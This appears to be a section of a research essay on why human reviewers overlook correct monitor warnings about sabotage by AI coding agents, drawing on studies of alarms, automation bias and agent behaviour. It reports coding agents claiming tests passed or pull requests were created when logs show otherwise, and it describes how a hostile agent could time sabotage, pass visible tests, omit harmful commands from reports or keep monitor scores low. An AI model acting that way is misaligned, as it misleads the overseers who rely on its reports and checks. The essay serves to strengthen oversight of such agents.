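Some ways of slowing reviewers down could fail because a reviewer can wait out a five-second delay while looking at another window, or type "confirm" without reading anything. A step that depends on the command's content seems more promising. For example, if the monitor suspects that a command will send customer records to an outside address, the tool could ask the reviewer to pick that address from a short list before approving. Reviewers would have to find the address to answer, although they might still not see why it was suspicious.

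The decisive detail also has to appear before people make up their minds. Chrome stated the specific certificate error in the main text of its warning, and Akhawe and Felt found that override rates differed by 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox first put the error behind a "Technical Details" link, which nobody in the sample clicked, and then listed it in the last confirmation box, where it made little difference.

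Forcing reviewers to pay attention takes time, so developers can't do it for every change. A ten-second step on each of the 209 flagged changes in the earlier example would take 35 minutes. Adding it to all 10,000 changes would take almost 28 hours, and by then the reviewers would probably be doing it without thinking.

### When harm is rare, people find less of it

A reviewer who acts on a warning and searches the flagged change for sabotage is more likely to miss it if reviewers rarely find anything in such searches. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. Later work found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners, so professional training doesn't remove it.

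When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner when they haven't found any.

Signal detection theory explains why people would demand more evidence. If almost every change is harmless, an odd-looking line is probably harmless too, and someone who wants to be right as often as possible should let it pass. The table shows how a reviewer with that goal would behave. It uses the bell curves from the earlier section on monitors, but with the centers closer together, at two standard deviations apart, so this reviewer is worse at detecting sabotage than the example monitor.

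| Share of inspected changes that are sabotaged | Sabotage caught | Harmless changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 5 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 4.3% | 29% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | Almost none |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, and only the threshold changes. Real reviewers may not adjust theirs this much. A reviewer who rarely sees a miss and hears complaints about every needless refusal may naturally try to be right as often as possible, even though that is a poor goal when a miss does much more damage than a false alarm.

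A monitor partly counteracts this effect because sabotage is more common among the changes it flags than among all changes. With one sabotaged change in 1,000, the example monitor raises the share of sabotage among the changes reviewed from 0.1% to 4.3%. The reviewer in the table would catch 29% of the sabotage it flags, so together they would stop about 26% of all sabotage. At the strict threshold described earlier, the monitor flags only 60% of sabotage, but 37% of its warnings are correct. The same reviewer would catch about 77% of the flagged sabotage, so together they would stop about 46% of all sabotage. These estimates assume that the reviewer's judgment is independent of the monitor's, which is optimistic if the same cases are difficult for both.

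Rarity can also lead reviewers to stop reading too early. Suppose a flagged change has a 4.3% chance of containing sabotage, and the reviewer reads half of it carefully and finds nothing. If the harmful line could be anywhere, the chance that it is in the other half is now about 2%. If the initial chance were 50%, it would still be 33% at that point, and few people would stop there. Reviewers who stop halfway will, on average, find at most half of the sabotage, however obvious it is.

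The remedy depends on whether the reviewer saw the harmful line. A reviewer who saw it and let it pass needs a reason to take it more seriously, while one who never reached it needs to be pointed to it or given a shorter change to read.

The effect may not be as large in code as in X-ray images, because recognizing a tool takes a glance, while recognizing sabotage may require following data through several files. Still, the experiments with coding agents fit the expected pattern. Players in Wauters's game, who met threats constantly, caught a much larger share of them than Anthropic's testers, who saw one each, though the two groups differed in many other ways.

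### Planting tests among the real work

Airports deal with rarity by making threats seem more common. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and then displays a notice that it was a test. Screeners get regular practice and feedback, and managers get a running estimate of how many threats the screeners catch.

A company could do the same with coding agents by mixing flagged, deliberately harmful changes into its reviewers' work. In the 10,000-change example, reviewers see 9 correct warnings and 200 false ones. Adding 41 tests would raise the share of harmful changes among the flagged ones to one in five. If the reviewer in the table adjusted fully to that rate, they would catch 5 or 6 of the 9 real cases instead of 2 or 3. They would also refuse about 9 harmless changes instead of 1, because such tests lower the threshold for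 refusing a change without making reviewers better at telling sabotage from honest code. Feedback might improve that skill if the tests resemble real sabotage.

The extra checks would cost $410 at the $10 each assumed earlier, on top of $2,090 for the real warnings. This is cheap if catching three more cases prevents losses close to the $1 million used in the previous example. A higher share would cost much more. Making half of the flagged changes harmful would take 191 tests and nearly double the reviewers' work. Tests without warnings could measure how well reviewers catch sabotage that the monitor misses, but making 1% of all 10,000 changes harmful would require 91 such tests.

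Tests would also measure how often a team's own reviewers comply with correct warnings, a figure missing from the research on coding agents. Forty-one tests would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. A company would need several hundred tests to tell whether a new warning design had raised the rate by ten percentage points.

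Planting harmful code to test reviewers is riskier than adding a picture to an X-ray. To test action approval, a company need only change the text on the screen, as Anthropic did in its trial. To test code review, it has to put the harmful lines in a change that looks real and make sure that an approved test never reaches the shared codebase, where other developers might build on it or deploy it.

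Good tests are also hard to write. An airport can reuse a picture of a knife in thousands of bags, but a planted change has to fit the project and the task the agent was given. If the tests all use the same few tricks, reviewers will learn to spot those tricks, and their scores will rise even though they are no better at catching real sabotage.

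## How trust in the agent competes with the warning

A reviewer who notices a warning and reads it to the end still has to decide whether to believe it. In the billing example, suppose the agent has worked on the report for three hours, and everything it has produced has run correctly, when the monitor flags one of its commands. The reviewer then has to weigh a warning from a monitor that has mostly been an interruption against the agent's record of useful work that afternoon.

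Psychologists have done much more research on how people rely on a single automated aid than on how they choose between two. Their classic experiments in simulated cockpits explain fairly well why people stop checking a machine that works, but are less clear about which machine people believe when two conflict.

### Why people stop checking automation that works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

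After about 20 minutes, people whose routine performed at a constant level were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied. But when participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's performance varied.

Complacency therefore seems to require both a machine that behaves predictably and other work that competes for the person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, emphasized the competing work. Both conditions are met when a developer answers email while an agent writes code. A warning should help by drawing attention back to the agent's work, so complacency doesn't easily explain why reviewers read correct warnings and dismiss them.

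### Following an aid against better evidence

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, describes what happens when an automated aid gives a wrong instruction. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight short flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It was right about 88 events, gave a wrong instruction for six and failed to announce the other six. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

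| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed events that the aid did not announce** | 41% | 3% |
| **Followed wrong instructions** | 65% | – |
| **Correct when the aid was right** | 94% | 82% |
| **Correct overall** | 89% | 84% |

Researchers call the mistakes in the top row errors of omission and those in the second row errors of commission. The correct information was on the same screen, but almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

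The aid still improved performance overall. At these rates, it would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about a fifth of events, assuming all mistakes are equally harmful. Coding agents probably commit sabotage far less often than that, so a reviewer who goes along with the agent will nearly always be right. But one of the rare mistakes can do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved.

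These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Asking developers whether they trust their agent may therefore reveal little about how they treat its proposals.

To find out whether the students had disregarded the gauges or never looked at them, Skitka gave 70 other students an imaginary emergency in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. These students were told whether each source was right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. There was also no general preference for automated advice in similar scenarios about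 a car and a nuclear power plant.

Skitka concludes that people follow bad instructions mainly because they act before checking anything else. The evidence is indirect because the scenarios involved no time pressure, joystick or real gauge. But it suggests that reviewers might weigh a warning sensibly if they had the relevant facts, including how often the monitor and the agent are right, which they rarely know in practice.

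In another of Skitka's experiments, telling people to check did not reliably reduce errors. The 144 students did the flying task alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some learned in training that they must verify each one. Adding a second person did not reliably reduce errors either. Students whose training described the two kinds of error followed 43% of wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

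The result for pairs is discouraging for companies that plan to add a second reviewer, but the second student also had a stack of multiplication problems to do and may have had little attention to spare. A colleague whose only job was to investigate the warning might do much better.

### Why trust in automation does not extend to the monitor

Skitka's aid resembles a monitor more than a coding agent, because it alerted users to things that needed attention. Her students followed it too readily. But people override many warnings, so something other than a general bias toward automation must determine which machine they follow. That bias alone would make reviewers believe a monitor's warnings too easily, and the main danger would be that they refuse harmless changes.

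The monitor's record is one likely reason. About 94% of the instructions from Skitka's aid were correct, compared with 4.3% of the warnings from the example monitor described earlier. Reviewers also see the working features the agent produces but not the hidden damage it does. With the monitor, they don't notice correct decisions about harmless changes, but false alarms interrupt them. The agent would therefore look better even if the two systems were equally accurate.

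Effort probably matters too. Following the aid saved Skitka's students the work of reading the gauges. A reviewer who follows a coding agent clicks once and continues the task, whereas one who follows the monitor has to investigate or have the agent find another approach. If automation bias is mostly a way to avoid looking for evidence, it will lead reviewers to favor whichever machine lets them finish with the least effort, which is usually the agent. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with a coding agent and a monitor.

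The reviewer also wants the agent to succeed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person approving an agent's command is often also the user waiting for its result. They recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. That would remove one reason to side with the agent, but it would take the time of a second person, who would know less about the task.

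One of Skitka's findings suggests that a reviewer might lean toward heeding the monitor's warning. In the nuclear scenario, people chose the source that recommended an emergency shutdown about 68% of the time, whether that was the computer or the gauges. They preferred acting on a possible danger to carrying on, and refusing a flagged command is a similar precaution.

But this preference depended on the consequences of stopping. In the car scenario, people tended to pull over for a possible engine fault when they were in a safe neighborhood, even if the warning came from the less reliable source. When the neighborhood was dangerous, the preference disappeared. Similarly, a reviewer with a free afternoon has less to lose by stopping to investigate a warning than one who has promised the billing report by five o'clock.

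How much an agent's good record should count depends on when a hostile agent would act. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent has a hostile goal, and expects a hostile agent to sabotage one action in 200 at random. After 200 harmless actions, the reviewer should lower that chance to about 0.4%. But if a hostile agent would wait until it had access to something valuable, 200 harmless actions early in the task are almost no evidence either way, and the chance should stay near 1%. The record is equally uninformative about the danger from instructions that someone planted in a web page, because the agent may have read that page a minute ago.

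Three hours of working code is good evidence that the agent can program but much weaker evidence that its next command is safe, and reviewers may easily confuse competence with safety. A monitor can add to the confusion, since correct warnings left some people trusting AI agents more in the experiment with manipulated agents described earlier.

### When the tests pass

A reviewer who doubts a warning will often look for other evidence, and in programming the obvious evidence is whether the code passes its tests. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, passing the tests ruled out the visible defects but not the silent ones.

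Participants nevertheless felt confident in most cases where they missed a silent defect. One said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

Other checks could also miss a defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing with canceled charges wouldn't necessarily expose this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Some participants asked the agent to write the tests, which can help someone who understands what the tests cover but doesn't provide an independent check.

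Sabotage makes passing tests even less informative. An agent can usually see the project's tests and often writes some of them, so a malicious agent could choose a change that passes them all. If the monitor flagged such a change and the reviewer reran the tests, they would pass and appear to support the agent, just as they would if the warning were wrong.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they had checked properly. In the first half of the session, their confidence on a five-point scale averaged 4.30 for silent defects they fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Seeing how their earlier solutions had done did not noticeably improve the match between their confidence and their results.

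Asking about effort worked better. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they fixed. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A tool could ask reviewers whether they had checked a flagged change more carefully than usual, but they would soon learn which answer let them continue.

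Overall, a visible failure did not make participants more suspicious of the agent for the rest of the session. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after. They did better immediately after a failure, but the advantage seemed to vanish once the agent had completed another task correctly. The same could happen after a correct warning. If the reviewer refuses the command and the agent then finds another approach that works, the reviewer could trust the agent again within the hour.

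Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, whose answers suggest why. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake or time was short. This is often sensible, but it fails when a task that needs checking looks like all the others.

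Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves have to understand it first, or the change won't work. Someone reviewing an agent's change can approve it without understanding it, and if the tests pass, nothing reveals that they didn't. People also tend to overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism, even a familiar one such as a can opener. Spinellis doesn't report an experiment, but the argument fits the high confidence of the people who missed defects. Reviewers who wrongly believe they understand a change have a poor basis for dismissing a warning about it.

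### The agent's account of its own work

The agent's explanation is even easier to consult than the tests. In the billing example, the agent might report that the flagged command sends a small sample of records to an outside service to check their format. The explanation is specific, fits the task and takes ten seconds to read. A human reviewer usually sees such explanations, but they are never part of the input to Anthropic's monitor.

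A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a command is harmless if the agent would also give one for a harmful command. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents explain 99% of harmless commands convincingly and 95% of harmful ones. If a warning has a 4.3% chance of being correct before the reviewer reads the explanation, a convincing explanation should lower that chance only to 4.1%, while an unconvincing one should raise it to 18%. Reviewers can therefore look for reasons for suspicion in an explanation, but a convincing one should not reassure them much. The real gap between the two rates could be wider, for instance if an agent misled by planted instructions openly repeated them.

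Mitchell and colleagues argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust. An explanation may be wrong, people rarely examine each detail, and it can act as an anchor that pulls their later judgments toward it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The agent's explanation may already have anchored a reviewer's judgment by the time they read the monitor's warning.

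An explanation is more likely to help when it makes checking easier and refers to something the agent did not write. A reviewer has to take "This command is safe" on trust. "This command sends only the two columns listed in the configuration file" could also be false, but the reviewer can open the file and check. Reviewers may still overestimate how much such explanations help them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues on an interface meant to help people find errors in agents' work, which raised users' confidence more than their accuracy.

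Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how well agents' reports match what the agents did. They took 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding-agent sessions that Zhang also used. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, its final report to the user and the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records automatically.

The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A language model that tried to reconstruct the kinds of action in the log from the report alone scored 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code. An incomplete report is therefore normal and gives little sign that anything went wrong.

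A report has to omit some actions, because a complete one would be as long as the log. If every action were equally likely to appear, a single harmful command would have about a 9% chance of being in the report, and an agent that wanted to hide the command would presumably leave it out. So when the monitor flags an action that the report does not mention, the omission gives a reviewer no reason to think the monitor is wrong.

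Reports also contained claims that the logs did not support.

| Agent's claim | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no command that ran a test |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edits and status checks, but no command that sent the changes |
| "Created PR #117." | Checks on an automated build, but no command that opened a pull request |

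An agent may state in a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, that "all tests pass" when it hasn't run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich allow that the agent may have assumed this result rather than made it up. A reviewer can't tell from the statement alone whether the agent ran the tests.

It isn't clear how common these claims are. The researchers had a language model compare claims with the logs, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts and found support for only 36 of the claims, while the model had accepted 66. Because the model was so lenient, the researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. They also chose the 99 claims to cover different kinds of verdict, so 36 out of 99 is not an estimate for all reports. The model's leniency is also a problem for anyone who hopes to have one model verify another's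 report.

Perhaps the most relevant finding concerns plans. For the sessions with a plan, a report and a log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

drift toward the plan = share of the report's steps that fit the plan − share that fit the log

where steps fit only if they appear in the same order. The result runs from −1 to 1. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But they did so increasingly as the agent departed from its plan. Between sessions that followed the plan exactly and sessions that departed from it completely, the predicted score rose by 0.77.

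The measure is coarse, since it sorts all steps into six broad types and most reports contain only a few. Part of the relationship may also be an artifact of the method, because the drift and the departure from the plan both depend on the same log. A log that matches few of the planned steps may match few of the reported ones for the same reason. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, report and log barely changed the result, so their lengths alone probably don't explain it.

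The study did not examine sabotage, but if the pattern holds there, it would make reviewers less likely to believe the monitor's warning. Sabotage departs from the plan the user agreed to, and reports tend to resemble the plan in sessions where the agent departs from it. The reviewer would then compare the warning with a coherent account of the task as originally described. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In SWE-chat, agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, presumably for innocent reasons in most cases.

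A warned reviewer should therefore check the action log before reading the agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that tools could link each claimed result to the action that verified it and flag claims that have none.

### Whether working with agents wears reviewers down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that while trust in the agent grows, the reviewer's skill declines, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared that operator is for the rare occasion when the system fails.

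Applied to coding agents, the argument is roughly that developers who delegate their programming spend less time searching for evidence and working through problems, so they gradually lose their knowledge of the codebase and their ability to recognize something abnormal. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. When a warning arrives, the reviewer finds it harder to judge the code unaided and depends more on the agent's explanation.

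Mitchell and colleagues also hypothesize a feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training. Tired reviewers approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so this training would produce more of them and give reviewers even less reason to look closely. Agents would become more persuasive without becoming safer, and reviewers would be more inclined each year to trust them over the monitor's warnings.

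One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as a long plan unfolds. This is a good reason to expect oversight to be hard, but it doesn't show that people's abilities will fall. They also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, arguing that people need the same critical abilities to use those tools.

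The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the argument for it. It includes developers' accounts of losing focus, research on skill loss in other fields, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. None of this measures whether a programmer who has used agents for a year is worse at judging a correct warning. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with AI agents and fixing silent defects. But their study observed only 36 participants at one point in time, so it could easily have missed a moderate decline.

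*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It followed 669 developers across 103 software projects before and after agents arrived. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Looking only at these developers, one would conclude that agents had made them careless.

Awan then compared them with 228 developers in projects where no agents were active. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the other group's, which removes trends that affect both. Reviews had also declined in the comparison projects, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development. Developers in projects with agents tested slightly more, put in about as much coding effort as before and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer.

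This seriously weakens the case for citing declining reviews as proof that agents cause complacency, but it matters less for Mitchell and colleagues' claim about skill. Awan measured what developers did in their projects, and a short review by someone who knows the code may catch more than a long one by someone who doesn't. The longer descriptions are also hard to interpret, since an agent may have written many of them.

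Developers in the comparison group, whose projects showed no visible agent activity, may still have used chatbots or code completion, which often leave no trace in a project's history. If those tools also make people review less carefully, the comparison would hide part of AI's effect. Awan's result would then show that coding agents add little to a decline that other AI tools had already begun.

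Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers regularly do some of their work without AI to keep their skills up. This could help reviewers judge flagged changes if agents are eroding those skills, but if reviews are getting shorter because teams are short of time, it would leave them even less time. A company could check whether agents are eroding skills by testing the same developers on planted defects every few months and comparing those who use agents heavily with those who rarely do.

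## Workload, interruption and the time a check takes

A reviewer who knows the code well and doesn't especially trust the agent may still lack the time to deal with a warning. There may be too many warnings, one may appear in the middle of other work, or checking it may take longer than the deadline allows. These problems need different remedies, though they all look like carelessness to an observer. Reducing the number of warnings does little for someone who gets a single warning while typing an urgent email, and better timing doesn't shorten a check that takes 15 minutes.

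### Too many warnings

In medical software, the number of warnings can matter more than the amount of work. Ancker and colleagues analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The software issued almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

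Clinicians who had more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders. But among those who got more reminders per visit, the share accepted was about 30% lower for each additional reminder. If the extra reminders caused that difference, going from three per visit to four would reduce the total number accepted by about 7%, because clinicians would accept fewer of the first three and the fourth would not make up for the loss.

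Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had first accepted it. Many of those overrides may have been sensible, since a patient who has refused a vaccine may well refuse it again.

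Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually tired of a reminder after its introduction. However, they could follow only six new reminders, and they cite an earlier study in which responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their measure of workload is also rough, because a part-time doctor with few visits a year can be as rushed during each one as a full-time colleague. The study therefore doesn't show that time pressure is harmless. In addition, no one judged which overrides were mistakes.

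The most useful lesson for a coding tool is probably to stop repeating a warning about a command the reviewer has already checked, unless the command or anything it runs has changed. The tool would need a way to confirm that the reviewer had checked the command. Otherwise, one hurried approval would silence every later warning about it.

People who receive too many warnings may turn some of them off. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitors, 30 of the 48 studies of alerts found mainly negative effects, such as more interruptions, and some hospital staff had deliberately turned alarms off.

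### Warnings in the middle of another task

People who try to do two things at once tend to do both worse, even when both are simple, an effect psychologists call dual-task interference. Most research on interruptions measures how much worse people do the interrupted task, but Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, measured how much worse people respond to the warning that interrupts them.

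In one study, 24 people learned which permissions a browser extension should never have and passed a quiz on them. Each person then judged 18 permission warnings under each of three conditions in a brain scanner. They made the wrong choice 7% of the time when they had nothing else to do, 23% of the time when they had to keep a seven-digit code in mind, and 9% of the time when the warning appeared just after they had recalled the code. When warnings interrupted the memory task, the scans showed less activity in a region that helps people retrieve what they have learned. The participants knew the rules but had trouble applying them while remembering a number.

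In a second experiment, 856 people watched and summarized a short online video. At one of nine moments, a message from Chrome offered to remove unwanted software.

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| **Waiting for a page to load** | 22% |
| **Waiting for a file to process** | 24% |
| **After the video** | 44% |
| **When the first page opened** | 45% |
| **When switching websites** | 46% |
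| **On the way to closing the window** | 74% |
| **While typing** | 78% |
| **During the video** | 79% |
| **While copying a code to another page** | 87% |

Jenkins and colleagues counted a person as ignoring the message only if they clicked neither of its buttons. Someone who dismissed it at once counted as having responded, so the 22% is not an override rate. If an agent stops until its permission request is answered, a reviewer can't ignore the request in this way. The more likely mistake is to approve it to get back to other work, so the first experiment, where people had to choose, is the better guide.

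Most warnings in code review can wait, as the browser message could, because nothing happens until someone merges the code. A tool could hold them until the developer stops typing. Delaying a request to approve an agent's action is more disruptive because the agent may sit idle in the meantime.

A pause between tasks isn't always a good time for a warning either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart. One explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal." Most of the reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study also appeared when clinicians opened a chart, which may have lowered their acceptance. A developer who returns to the agent with a new instruction in mind may likewise have a specific goal. The wait after giving the instruction, which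 resembles waiting for a page to load, might be a better time to show a warning about code the agent has already written.

### When people can check an alarm

False alarms do much less damage when people have a quick way to check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) showed this in four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. The researchers varied the share of correct alarms from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

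In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. The group's average response looked like the probability matching that Bliss and colleagues had reported, but only some individuals came close to matching. Ignoring the alarms was reasonable when most were false, because participants lost no more points for missing a fault than for making a needless correction.

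In the second experiment, a new group could inspect the container before deciding, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Almost everyone checked. Even when only 10% of alarms were correct, nobody ignored more than 90% of them, and participants decided correctly on 98% of alarms. They did worse when 70% of alarms were correct, because they often accepted alarms without checking.

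Because of this diligence, people in the groups whose alarms were correct half the time or less completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. They seem to have found missing a fault worse than raising a false alarm, although the penalties were equal.

Manzey and colleagues made checking alarms harder in two ways. Nearly doubling the time a check took, to about 14 seconds, reduced checking only slightly. Giving people a third task reduced it more. When 10% of alarms were correct, people with the extra task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Most people still checked when 30% were correct.

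These results suggest that companies could get more from reviewers by reducing their other work than by making each check slightly faster. But the evidence comes from checks that took seconds and always gave the right answer. A check of a flagged change may take many minutes and still leave the reviewer unsure. Also, only 4.3% of the example monitor's warnings are correct, a lower share than for any alarm in these experiments.

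### What ten hours of checking can cover

The section on why most warnings about rare sabotage are false describes a monitor that produced 209 warnings per 10,000 changes, nine of them correct. If each check takes 15 minutes, reviewers need about 52 hours to check them all. The version with a false alarm rate of 0.1% produced 19 warnings, also with nine correct, and checking those takes less than five hours.

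Fifteen minutes is a plausible time for checking a warning about an ordinary bug. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) estimates from interviews at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that inspecting one automated bug warning takes 10 to 20 minutes, depending on whether a second person also looks. Sabotage could take longer to confirm, since someone may have designed it to look innocent.

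Suppose the reviewers have only ten hours, enough for 40 checks. If they pick 40 of the 209 warnings at random, they will check, on average, fewer than two of the nine correct ones. There is a 14% chance that they check none of the nine.

Starting with the highest-scored warnings works far better. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 40 highest-scored warnings would include about seven of the sabotaged changes.

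| Warnings checked | Time | Sabotaged changes checked, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **All 209** | 52 hours | 9 |
| **40 of the 209, at random** | 10 hours | 1.7 |
| **40 of the 209, highest scores first** | 10 hours | 7.3 |
| **All 19 from the more accurate monitor** | 4.75 hours | 9 |

Reviewers could also look quickly at all 209 warnings, but they would have less than three minutes for each. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, even people who missed a silent defect spent almost six minutes on the task. Three minutes might be enough to recognize blatant sabotage or dismiss an obvious false alarm, but probably not much else.

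This ranking works even if the monitor's scores aren't accurate probabilities, because only their order matters when the number of reviews is fixed. A monitor that rates every change ten times too dangerous still puts them in the same order. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) explains why only order matters in the similar problem of choosing which AI answers to review. Ties do more harm than inflated scores. If 100 harmless changes and the nine flagged sabotaged ones all get the top score, reviewers have to choose among them at random, and 40 checks would reach only about three of the nine.

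Ranking also leaves the low-scored warnings unchecked. An attacker who learns how to keep scores low could avoid review entirely, and the company would have no evidence of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people understand the research that AI does for them, recommends choosing some cases at random so that auditors can follow trends. Here, using five of the 40 checks on a random sample of the remaining warnings would lower the expected number of sabotaged changes checked only from 7.3 to 7.2.

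Random sampling alone, however, often misses rare sabotage. By the same proposal's calculation, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of cases are failures. If only nine of 209 warnings were correct, 17 random checks would have only slightly better than even odds of finding one.

The company also has to decide what to do with the changes behind the 169 warnings that nobody checks. If it lets them all through, about two will be sabotaged. If they wait for a reviewer, the backlog grows by 42 hours of work for every 10,000 changes, and developers will soon look for ways to avoid the wait. Refusing them all would stop the sabotage but also block about 167 harmless changes.

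### Approving under a deadline

Developers describe making similar choices without any formal ranking. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the real rate of careless approval may well be higher.

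In the interviews, one developer said of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything," and planned to test the result later and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a rush, and a third complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. In the survey, 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

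About 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they actually do, a warning is more likely to get their attention when the request already looks risky than when it looks routine.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had a flaw that could let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent do everything without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval gave the user too little information to judge it, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. A few reports involved both problems.

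A clearer or better-timed warning inside a permission request can't help someone who has switched the requests off. Zhong and colleagues argue that many users do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In the 31 reports of uninformative requests, more time alone might not have helped, because users would have had to find out for themselves what the command would do.

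The reports don't show how risky it is to approve everything, because nobody knows how often people do so without trouble, and people tend to publish dramatic failures. Most of the reported harm seems to have come from agents' mistakes rather than sabotage. Flaws in the agents' built-in safeguards contributed to 218 of the reported cases, about twice as many as user review did.

### Who pays for the delay

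With the example monitor, reviewers spend nearly six hours checking warnings for each one that is correct. Someone who makes one check every working day would find sabotage about once a month, and on the other days the check would only delay their work. With the more accurate monitor, reviewers spend about half an hour on checks for each correct warning.

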